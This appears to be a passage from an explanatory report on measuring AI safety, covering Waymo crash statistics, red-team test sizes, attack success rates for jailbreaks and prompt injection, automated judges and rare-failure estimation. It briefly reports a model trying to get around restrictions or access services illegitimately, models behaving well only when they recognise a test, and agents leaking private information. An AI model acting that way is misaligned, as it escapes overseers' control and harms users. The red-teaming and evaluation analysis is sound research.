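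In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the two records comparable. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation. They began with 1,692 crash reports from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024, and had 977 incidents after merging duplicates. They then removed events that were not crashes, events away from public roads, cases in which a human was driving, and two incidents with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

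The three researchers read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They tried to ignore damage to expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, a reduction of 68% (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

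That result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Of their 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 would make Waymo's crash rate 83% higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 they marked "yes" would make it 88% lower. As a check, they searched the reports for mentions of police involvement and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. Their ordering therefore seems sound, and including the "maybe" cases was the cautious choice.

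Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3% above the human rate. But Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The confidence interval for the rate ratio is about 0.1 to 3.7, so Waymo could have been much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

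### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police figures for a wider area that includes Oakland.

Teoh and colleagues also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes, leaving out those that a human driver would probably not have reported. Waymo finds a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while the figures in their study give 76%. Combining Waymo's crash rate with their benchmark would give only 47%, but that comparison would be unfair because the two are based on different definitions of a crash.

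People also disagree about which human drivers the cars should have to beat. Streetsblog USA (2026), a transport news site, calls the average human driver far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from how people drive now, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

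A stricter benchmark would probably shrink the reduction without reversing it. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. The difference in serious crashes would stop being significant only if Waymo's benchmark were more than six times too high. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers with the newest cars.

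Empty cars also make the comparison harder. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone. But Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deploys are down 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

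### Why other companies are missing

The 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept include 50 involving Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, and 10 involving Zoox. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, so nobody can turn these counts into comparable national rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that NHTSA intended the reports mainly for tracking defects and enforcing recalls. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes watching for incidents from comparing systems.

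California is a partial exception because companies there have given state regulators some mileage figures. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used these figures to compare Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers did, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Waymo's record is therefore poor evidence about driverless cars from other companies.

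Jang compared types of crash, which made it possible to include every company without knowing its mileage. In a rear-end crash between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them from behind.

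This comparison uses the number of times a car is struck as a proxy for exposure, which would be misleading if driverless cars brake abruptly and get struck more often as a result. Teoh and colleagues' mileage-based data show no sign of this for Waymo. Its cars were struck from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval for that estimate includes no difference.

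Jang also shows that the federal reports can easily mislead. Waymo records "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise recorded a remote operator. A researcher who selects only crashes marked "none" between 2021 and 2024 gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because companies tow cars that have little damage but can't resume driving themselves. In 791 crashes only the driverless car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.

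When Jang leaves Waymo out, the other companies' cars strike the vehicle ahead about 14 times for every 100 times they are struck, with an interval from 0 to 45. This suggests that these cars also seldom cause rear-end crashes, but they could still crash more often per mile than human drivers, as Cruise did in San Francisco.

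## How large must a red-team test be, and when are two results comparable?

Waymo needed years of driving to record enough crashes for a comparison. Red-teamers can provoke failures instead of waiting for them, and send a model thousands of prompts before its release. A few hundred prompts can show that a model fails on less than 1% of prompts of a certain kind. Showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one can take nearly ten thousand prompts, and the comparison is only fair if both tests measured the same thing.

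### What a clean run is worth

Suppose a model answers every prompt in a test safely. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Either the model is unsafe and fails on a share p of prompts, or its failure rate is acceptable, at r times p. The chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ for the unsafe model and (1 − rp)ⁿ for the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio is:

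Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

After the test, the odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is safe.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, a run with no failures has a likelihood ratio of 0.073 for unsafe over acceptable. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely should then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 7%.

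If the unsafe rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is 0.005%, the same clean run gives a likelihood ratio of 0.974, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 49.3%. Both models would almost certainly pass, so a pass does little to tell them apart. Some real misbehaviour is this rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored internally.

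How small the ratio must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and that the odds before the test are O. The developer should then deploy only if Λ is at most τ = 1/(L × O). Solving for n gives the number of prompts that a clean run needs:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

Kaur's regulator, for whom L is 100, needs a ratio of 0.01 when starting from even odds. That takes 915 prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

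These numbers are sensitive to the regulator's assumptions. If the regulator initially puts the chance that the model is unsafe at only one in ten, 478 prompts are enough at the 1% rate. Kaur also usually sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one, which makes the two hypotheses hard to tell apart. If the acceptable rate is a tenth of the unsafe one, the number of prompts needed falls from 915 to 509.

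A single failure in the 520 prompts can raise or lower the odds that a model is unsafe, depending on the failure rate that counts as unsafe. If that rate is 1%, an unsafe model would fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe almost sevenfold. If the rate is 0.01%, a single failure nearly doubles those odds.

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the most that one result within a given budget can shift the odds that a system is unsafe. With 100,000 independent prompts and an acceptable failure rate half the unsafe one, even a run with no failures cannot halve those odds if the unsafe rate is below about 14 in a million. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare. The budget of 100,000 is an assumption. Automated testers can send many more prompts, but finding that many independent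 ones is much harder.

### Certifying one model and comparing two

Certifying a model here means showing that its failure rate is below a limit. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, testing a model on 299 independent prompts without a failure rules out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. Kaur audited eight widely used test suites and found that seven are at least that large. Ruling out a 0.1% failure rate with the same confidence takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has 2,100. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of passing every prompt in AdvBench.

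None of the eight suites is large enough to compare two models whose failure rates are around 1%. A two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. The eight suites have between 14.9% and 59.3% power in an easier, one-sided test, and AdvBench has 22.6%.

The table gives Kaur's figures for several goals. The two rounded figures in the last row come from applying the usual formula to lower rates.

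| Goal of the test | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe, with a clean run | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Rule out this rate with 95% confidence, with a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold, with a clean run | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Detect that a new model halves this rate (prompts per model) | 4,670 | about 47,000 | about 470,000 |

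Certification seems to require so few prompts partly because 299 are enough only for a model that hardly ever fails. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 prompts. To certify that its rate is below 1% with 80% power, testers would need roughly 1,900 prompts and have to allow up to 12 failures.

A one-sided comparison of the same two rates still takes 3,679 prompts on each model, or nearly four times as many in total as the certification. A comparison needs more because the old model's rate is an estimate, whereas the certification's 1% limit is fixed. The added uncertainty roughly doubles the prompts needed per model, and there are two models to test.

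The audit depends on failure rates that Kaur had to assume, because published estimates for leading models are sparse. At the 8% rate Kaur assumes for common kinds of harm, half of the suites are large enough to detect a drop to 4%. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, contains 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is therefore a guide to the size of a test and provides little information about the quality of any suite.

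A developer that doesn't know its models' failure rates can plan its test around a total number of failures instead. At failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, 4,670 prompts per model produce about 47 and 23 failures. That total of 70 is the same number a company needs when it compares incidents in real use. The developer can run a small pilot test to estimate roughly how many prompts it needs to reach that total.

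Small tests work well when failures are common. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 AI agents the same 117 everyday tasks and checked whether the agents passed on private information that the recipient should not have seen. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 46.2%, and their confidence intervals are far apart. In a smaller experiment with 12 to 22 usable runs per condition, they found no detectable difference between two ways of showing agents the screen, and they rightly did not call the two equivalent.

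### What counts as one trial

All these calculations treat prompts as independent, but testers often write many prompts from one template. A model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others too. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family. The intra-cluster correlation ρ is 0 if results within a family are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the effective sample size about 153, too few to rule out a 1% failure rate.

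Even a tiny correlation between questions in the same group can greatly increase the number of questions needed when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 categories. Telling apart the models ranked fourth and fifth would take 432 questions if they were all independent, but 13,621 after correcting for correlation within categories, which is more than the benchmark has. With about 860 questions per category, a correlation below 0.04 is enough to cause this increase. The result also depends on how the questions are grouped. Of nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, three remained distinguishable with the 14 categories, four with finer subject groups and none with groups based on difficulty.

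Writing more prompts of the same kinds does little to fix this. With ten families and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can never exceed 100, however many prompts each family contains. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that AI test sets often draw on only two to ten sources, and that with so few, even the standard corrections understate the uncertainty. Adding new sources helps far more than adding more prompts from existing ones. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) finds dependence between prompts in several widely used benchmarks, so the problem is not limited to badly made tests.

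Several answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts they judged at least one answer more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users see individual answers, and the card doesn't give enough information to work out how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

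Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial. Under this rule, an independent repetition starts from scratch, with a different tester or a new automated run that has no access to earlier results. The rule is cautious, because a tester who drops one idea and tries an unrelated one has arguably begun something close to a new trial.

The size of a test can depend heavily on what counts as one trial. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents in a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, an average of nearly 590 each. If everyone made the same number of attempts, and the results of attempts by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the competition would provide about as much information as 4,600 independent attempts. If each person's whole campaign counts as one trial, the competition has 464 trials.

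### Tests that break every model

One campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break the model, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one ninth. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence at an unsafe rate of 0.1%.

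If the team would instead break both kinds of model 90% of the time, the ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9), or 1, so neither a failed nor a successful campaign is evidence of whether a model is safe. If it would break acceptable models 85% of the time and the other kind still 90%, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than one by the team in the first example. Kaur invented these percentages to show the principle, and nobody has published comparable figures for real testers.

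An attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of how informative a test is. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming model, found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red is clearly better at finding weaknesses. But to know how strongly GPT-Red's failure to break a model suggests that the model is safe, OpenAI would also need to know how often GPT-Red breaks models that are acceptably safe.

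The 90% figure has to come from a positive control, a model that the testers already know is unsafe and attack in the same way as the model being tested. Without one, a failed campaign may only mean that the testers lacked skill. Developers already have suitable models. Anthropic's system card mentions a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5 with no safeguards, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains deliberately misaligned models to test whether its monitoring detects them. Kaur finds that developers almost never publish their testers' success rate against such models.

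A handful of control campaigns gives only a rough estimate of the testers' success rate. If testers break the control in all ten campaigns, their true success rate could still be as low as 74%. At that rate, and with a 10% success rate against acceptable models, one failed campaign would lower the odds that the tested model is unacceptable by a factor of 3.5 instead of nine.

The control must also resemble the model under test. A model with no safeguards is easier to break than one whose safeguards have a subtle flaw, and some models may recognise a test and behave well only during it. In either case, the control makes the testers look more capable than they are.

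Developers need to test harmless requests too, since a safeguard that blocks everything would pass any red-team test. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety screen for AI-assisted genetic design, reports that the screen refused none of 288 legitimate research requests and gives an upper limit of 1.03% for the true refusal rate. Refusals also distorted Goel and Gurevych's results. GPT-5.4 leaked private information in 18.8% of all tasks, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked information in 32.4% of those it attempted.

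### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be compared if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence) and the tests measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). What a rate estimates depends on the attackers' goals, what the attackers may do and what counts as success. If two tests differ in these respects, using more prompts makes each rate more precise, but the rates still measure different things.

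Red-team tests often differ in the number of attempts per prompt. One study reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on the same model. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 answers to each prompt and counted a success if the highest-scoring answer was harmful. For the second, they generated one answer per prompt. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. The two rates therefore don't show which method works better.

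A reader can't reliably convert a success rate for one attempt into a rate for many. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. The rates were 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for a hundred. The reported rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, even with many attempts.

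The number of attempts allowed per scenario can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A has a 5% chance of failing at each attempt in every scenario, while system B always fails in a tenth of scenarios and never in the others. After one attempt per scenario, B's expected failure rate is twice A's. After a hundred, attackers have broken A in 99% of scenarios and B in 10%.

In tests on a small open model, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that one attack method led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after they changed how many answers each could use. They also changed how the leading method searched, so the number of answers may not fully explain the reversal. They ran no significance tests, but gaps this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with only 50 prompts.

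Leading developers' published figures differ in the same way. VentureBeat compared their safety documents and found that Anthropic gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score on its own test.

Different sets of prompts can matter even more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. A competitor with a rate of 1% would look 20 times worse than Sol if compared with the first figure, and almost four times better if compared with the second.

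Some test sets also contain prompts that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which models "failed" 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. One prompt asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A model that answers harmless questions would look unsafe on such a test, and adding more prompts like these would not correct that.

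### Judges that make mistakes

People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually rely on an automated judge, often another language model. Suppose the judge flags a share T of the harmful answers and, by mistake, a share F of the harmless ones. If a system's true attack success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be:

Tα + F(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Half of each system's answers are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from system A, and 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless answers from system B. The measured rates are therefore 46% for A and 60% for B. With 520 prompts per system, this false difference would be highly significant, and a larger test would make it more significant.

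A judge that makes the same mistakes on both systems can make a real difference between them harder to detect, though it won't create a false one. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. The measured rates are 1.9% and 1.4%, because most of the flagged answers are false alarms. Detecting the difference would then take about 13,000 prompts per model instead of 4,670.

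Judges can disagree widely about the same attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack method that succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a program that looked only for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to an AI judge that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares AI judges with people on more than 6,000 answers from red-team tests. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This probably understates how well they do in a whole test, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged, which left out most obvious refusals. More usefully, the study found that judge errors favoured some attacks over others. In one case, the attack with the highest measured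 success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

Counting an attack as successful if any one of many attempts succeeds makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 392 harmless answers 98% of the time. A model that never gives a harmful answer would then appear to have a 98% attack success rate.

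Collecting more AI verdicts on the same answer helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten verdicts from one model on the same answer were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine different AI judges were worth about two independent ones, on a task unrelated to safety. AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so testers need people to check a sample of the verdicts.

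Judges do much better when the criteria are precise. Goel and Gurevych listed in advance which pieces of information an agent must not reveal in each task. When they replaced their judge with a model from a different family, 99.8% of the verdicts on leaks stayed the same, and their scores also agreed closely with those of human annotators.

An imperfect judge can still support some comparisons if its errors have known limits. Suppose a judge flags 60% of one system's answers as harmful and 10% of another's, and human checks show that, for each system, it flags 70% to 95% of harmful answers and at most 5% of harmless ones. Ignoring chance variation, the true rate of harmful answers is then at least 61% for the first system and at most 14% for the second. If the measured rates were 12% and 10%, the possible true rates would overlap, so the test would not show which system was worse.

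### From test prompts to real use

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. A model could pass a million test prompts and still fail often in real use if it fails on a kind of request the test doesn't include. Kaur compared two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions.

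That comparison covers ordinary users, but tests of this kind are meant to resemble attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show how closely they do. Skilled attackers are a particular problem. After 6,000 attempts to hijack an AI assistant failed in a public challenge, Willison (2026) warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%, but it would set no limit for more sophisticated ones.

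Better statistics can close part of this gap. NIST has published a method for estimating, with a margin of error, how well a model would do on questions beyond those in a benchmark. This helps if real requests resemble the test questions, but it cannot correct for kinds of request that the test leaves out.

A developer can compare two safeguards without knowing exactly how often either fails in real use, as long as the test gets the ratio of their failure rates right. If safeguard B lets through half as many attacks as A both in the test and in real use, the test gives the right ratio even if real attacks succeed a thousand times less often than test attacks. The developer can check whether the ratio is likely to hold in real use by calculating it separately for each type of attack. If B halves the success rate of every type, the overall ratio probably depends little on the mix of attacks.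 If B stops nearly all attacks of one type and none of another, the ratio in real use depends on how often attackers use each type.

### What developers could report at no extra cost

Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how strongly the results depended on one another. In draft guidance, NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov, but readers can't check an interval without the counts used to calculate it.

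Developers already have most of the missing information when a test ends. They could publish the number of failures and trials, what they counted as one trial, and how many prompts came from each template or tester. They could also publish the judge's instructions and the result of every attempt. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes one record per attempt, which would let readers work out failure rates for different numbers of attempts. If the prompts are dangerous, a developer could release these records without the prompt text.

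Many developers would have to run extra campaigns to report everything on a longer list of items, because the list includes success rates against a positive control and against acceptable models. Kaur's claim that developers already have all of this information is therefore too optimistic. Checking the judge takes a little work too. People would have to label about 140 harmless answers from each of two systems to have an 80% chance of noticing that the judge wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers from one and 30% from the other.

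## Can a rare failure rate be measured without waiting for failures?

Comparing two models that fail on about one prompt in 10,000 takes nearly half a million prompts for each, and almost all the answers are fine. Several research groups have therefore developed ways to make a failure more common, measure how often it happens under those conditions, and calculate the original rate from the result. The most accurate of these methods usually come within a factor of three of the true rate. This is often enough to show that a model is well below a limit, but not enough to show that one model fails half as often as another.

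### Why direct counting is so expensive

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures researchers have seen. After k failures, the typical chance error is about 1/√k of the rate, so reducing the error to 10% takes 100 failures. Seeing that many takes 10,000 answers if the model fails once in 100 answers, and 10 million if it fails once in 100,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 100 billion for failures that happen once in a billion answers.

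Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an example of a failure that a smaller test can miss. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write code that compares two secret codes safely. An ordinary comparison can take longer when more of a guess is right, and this timing helps an attacker. The model fails if it uses an ordinary comparison instead of a special function that avoids the timing difference.

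Samples of 2,000 answers each from the original and fine-tuned models typically contain no failures. By the rule of three, both failure rates are then below 0.15%, but this doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped. It took a few hundred thousand answers to confirm by direct counting that it did.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because the prompts that cause it do so only occasionally. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a thousand safe answers and then a harmful one.

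Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. At first, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers per request it had given them to more.

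Earlier, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs that were rare only because few prompts triggered them. They gave random prompts to tiny models with no randomness in their answers and measured how often a model produced a particular token (a word or part of a word). The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and establishing them took over four billion prompts. With only about 65,000 runs of the model, searching for prompts that triggered the token and then correcting for the search worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both worked better than direct counting.

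The search can also find no triggering prompt, which gives an estimated rate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this often happens for the rarest tokens. They also found that the best method depends on whether underestimating the rate is worse than overestimating it. A method that tends to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, and their own method usually did better when they penalised both errors about equally.

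Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) dealt with both kinds of rarity in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured each prompt's probability p of producing a harmful answer, then forecast p for the worst prompt in a much larger set. They converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and found that the highest score among n prompts rises roughly linearly with ln n. They could therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a larger n.

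Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They assumed that later prompts would be like the tested ones, so their forecasts don't allow for attackers who change their approach.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling means drawing answers from an altered model that fails often, then weighting each failure to correct for the alteration. The weight is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of all the answers drawn.

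In this invented example, a customer service model sometimes reveals a password or a home address.

| Failure | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals a password | 2 in a million | 5% | 0.00004 | 50 |
| Reveals an address | 8 in a million | 10% | 0.00008 | 100 |

The weights add up to 50 × 0.00004 + 100 × 0.00008 = 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 answers gives 10 in a million, which is the original model's total failure rate. Direct counting would take about 100,000 answers to find one failure.

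Real failures take too many forms to list, but researchers need weights only for the failures they sample. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

The method usually underestimates the failure rate if the altered model rarely produces an important kind of failure. Suppose the model reveals an address only once in 100,000 answers. Then 99% of batches of 1,000 answers contain no such failure, and the estimate is about 2 in a million, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1% of batches, a single address has a weight of 0.8 and raises the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. The average over many batches is still correct, so statisticians call the method unbiased, but a researcher with only one batch can't tell from it that the estimate is too low.

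Angell and colleagues "steered" the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

### Amplify, locate, estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues get their altered model by reversing the fine-tuning. Their method, ALE, has three steps.

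The researchers first amplify the failure. If p is a token's probability under the original model and q its probability under the fine-tuned one, its probability under the altered model is proportional to:

p × (p/q)^α

The altered model is the fine-tuned model at α = −1 and the original model at α = 0. As α rises above 0, the altered model moves further from the fine-tuned model, and failures become more common.

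Next they look for a good value of α. If α is too low, there are few failures to count, and if it is too high, nearly every answer fails and the rate levels off. In between, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in roughly a straight line. Judging answers at many values of α to find this range would take a lot of work, so the researchers instead measure how far the altered model's probabilities have moved from the original's, which requires no judging. They convert this distance into a rough substitute for the failure rate and choose the highest α at which the substitute still rises steadily, which was 4.5 for the secret codes.

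Finally they estimate the rates. They draw 1,024 new answers at the chosen α and judge each one. In one such batch for the secret codes, 124 answers failed, or 12%. To follow the line back down they also need its slope, which they get from the same failures. For each failing answer, they calculate how fast the logarithm of its probability rises with α. The average over all the failures is the slope s. If the failure rate at the chosen level α* is P*, the estimated rate at any other level β is:

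P(β) = P* × e^((β − α*)s)

Setting β to 0 gives the original model's rate, and setting it to −1 gives the fine-tuned model's.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates for which direct counting had found at least five failures. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them, and the method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 judged answers and roughly 2,000 that didn't need judging. Direct counting with 1,024 answers per rate found no failures for 30 of 49 rates.

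These results come from one small model and short pieces of code. ALE also gives no estimate when more than half the amplified answers fail. The researchers added this rule after collecting the direct counts for a case it affected. Without it, ALE would have overestimated the two rates in that case by factors of 11 and 71.

### Other ways to reach rare failures

Other methods published in 2026 differ in what researchers sample and how much access to the model they need.

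| Method | What researchers sample | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| ALE | The model with its fine-tuning reversed | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning |
| Steering | The model with its internal activity changed | Access to internal activity, and examples of failures |
| Iterative unalignment | The model retrained to fail more often | The model's weights, and a training signal that leads towards the failure |
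| Weighted ensemble sampling | The original model, with more continuations of promising partial answers | Access to internal activity, and a score for how bad an answer is |
| Trajectory sampling | The original model's answers, repeatedly cut and rewritten | Answers only, and a score that rises gradually towards the failure |

Yang and colleagues developed iterative unalignment, which can estimate the rates of the rarest events. They mostly tested it on whether a model's text contains a particular word, because they could calculate the true rate separately. For events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 answers to estimate the rate within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while direct counting would have needed 92 million. Even including the computing used for retraining, the method took several hundred times less computing. But an estimate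 that can be ten times too high or too low is of little use for comparing two safeguards.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failure rates without altering the model. The method pauses the model partway through many answers, groups similar ones, and continues more of those that seem likely to end in a failure. Each answer carries a weight that corrects for this selection. In a test where a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, one version of the method gave an average over 40 runs that was within 1% of the true rate. But estimates from single runs of 14,336 answers varied by more than the rate itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as direct counting. A version that used the toxicity score alone, without the model's internal activity, was less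 efficient than direct counting.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies trajectory sampling, a method from statistical physics, to language models. The method cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and uses a score to decide whether to keep it. Over many repetitions, the answers drift towards the rare behaviour, and a calculation then recovers the original rates. The paper uses this to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Outsiders could use the method on a company's model because it needs only the model's answers. However, in tests by Yang and colleagues, the method produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

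### Can the errors cancel in a comparison?

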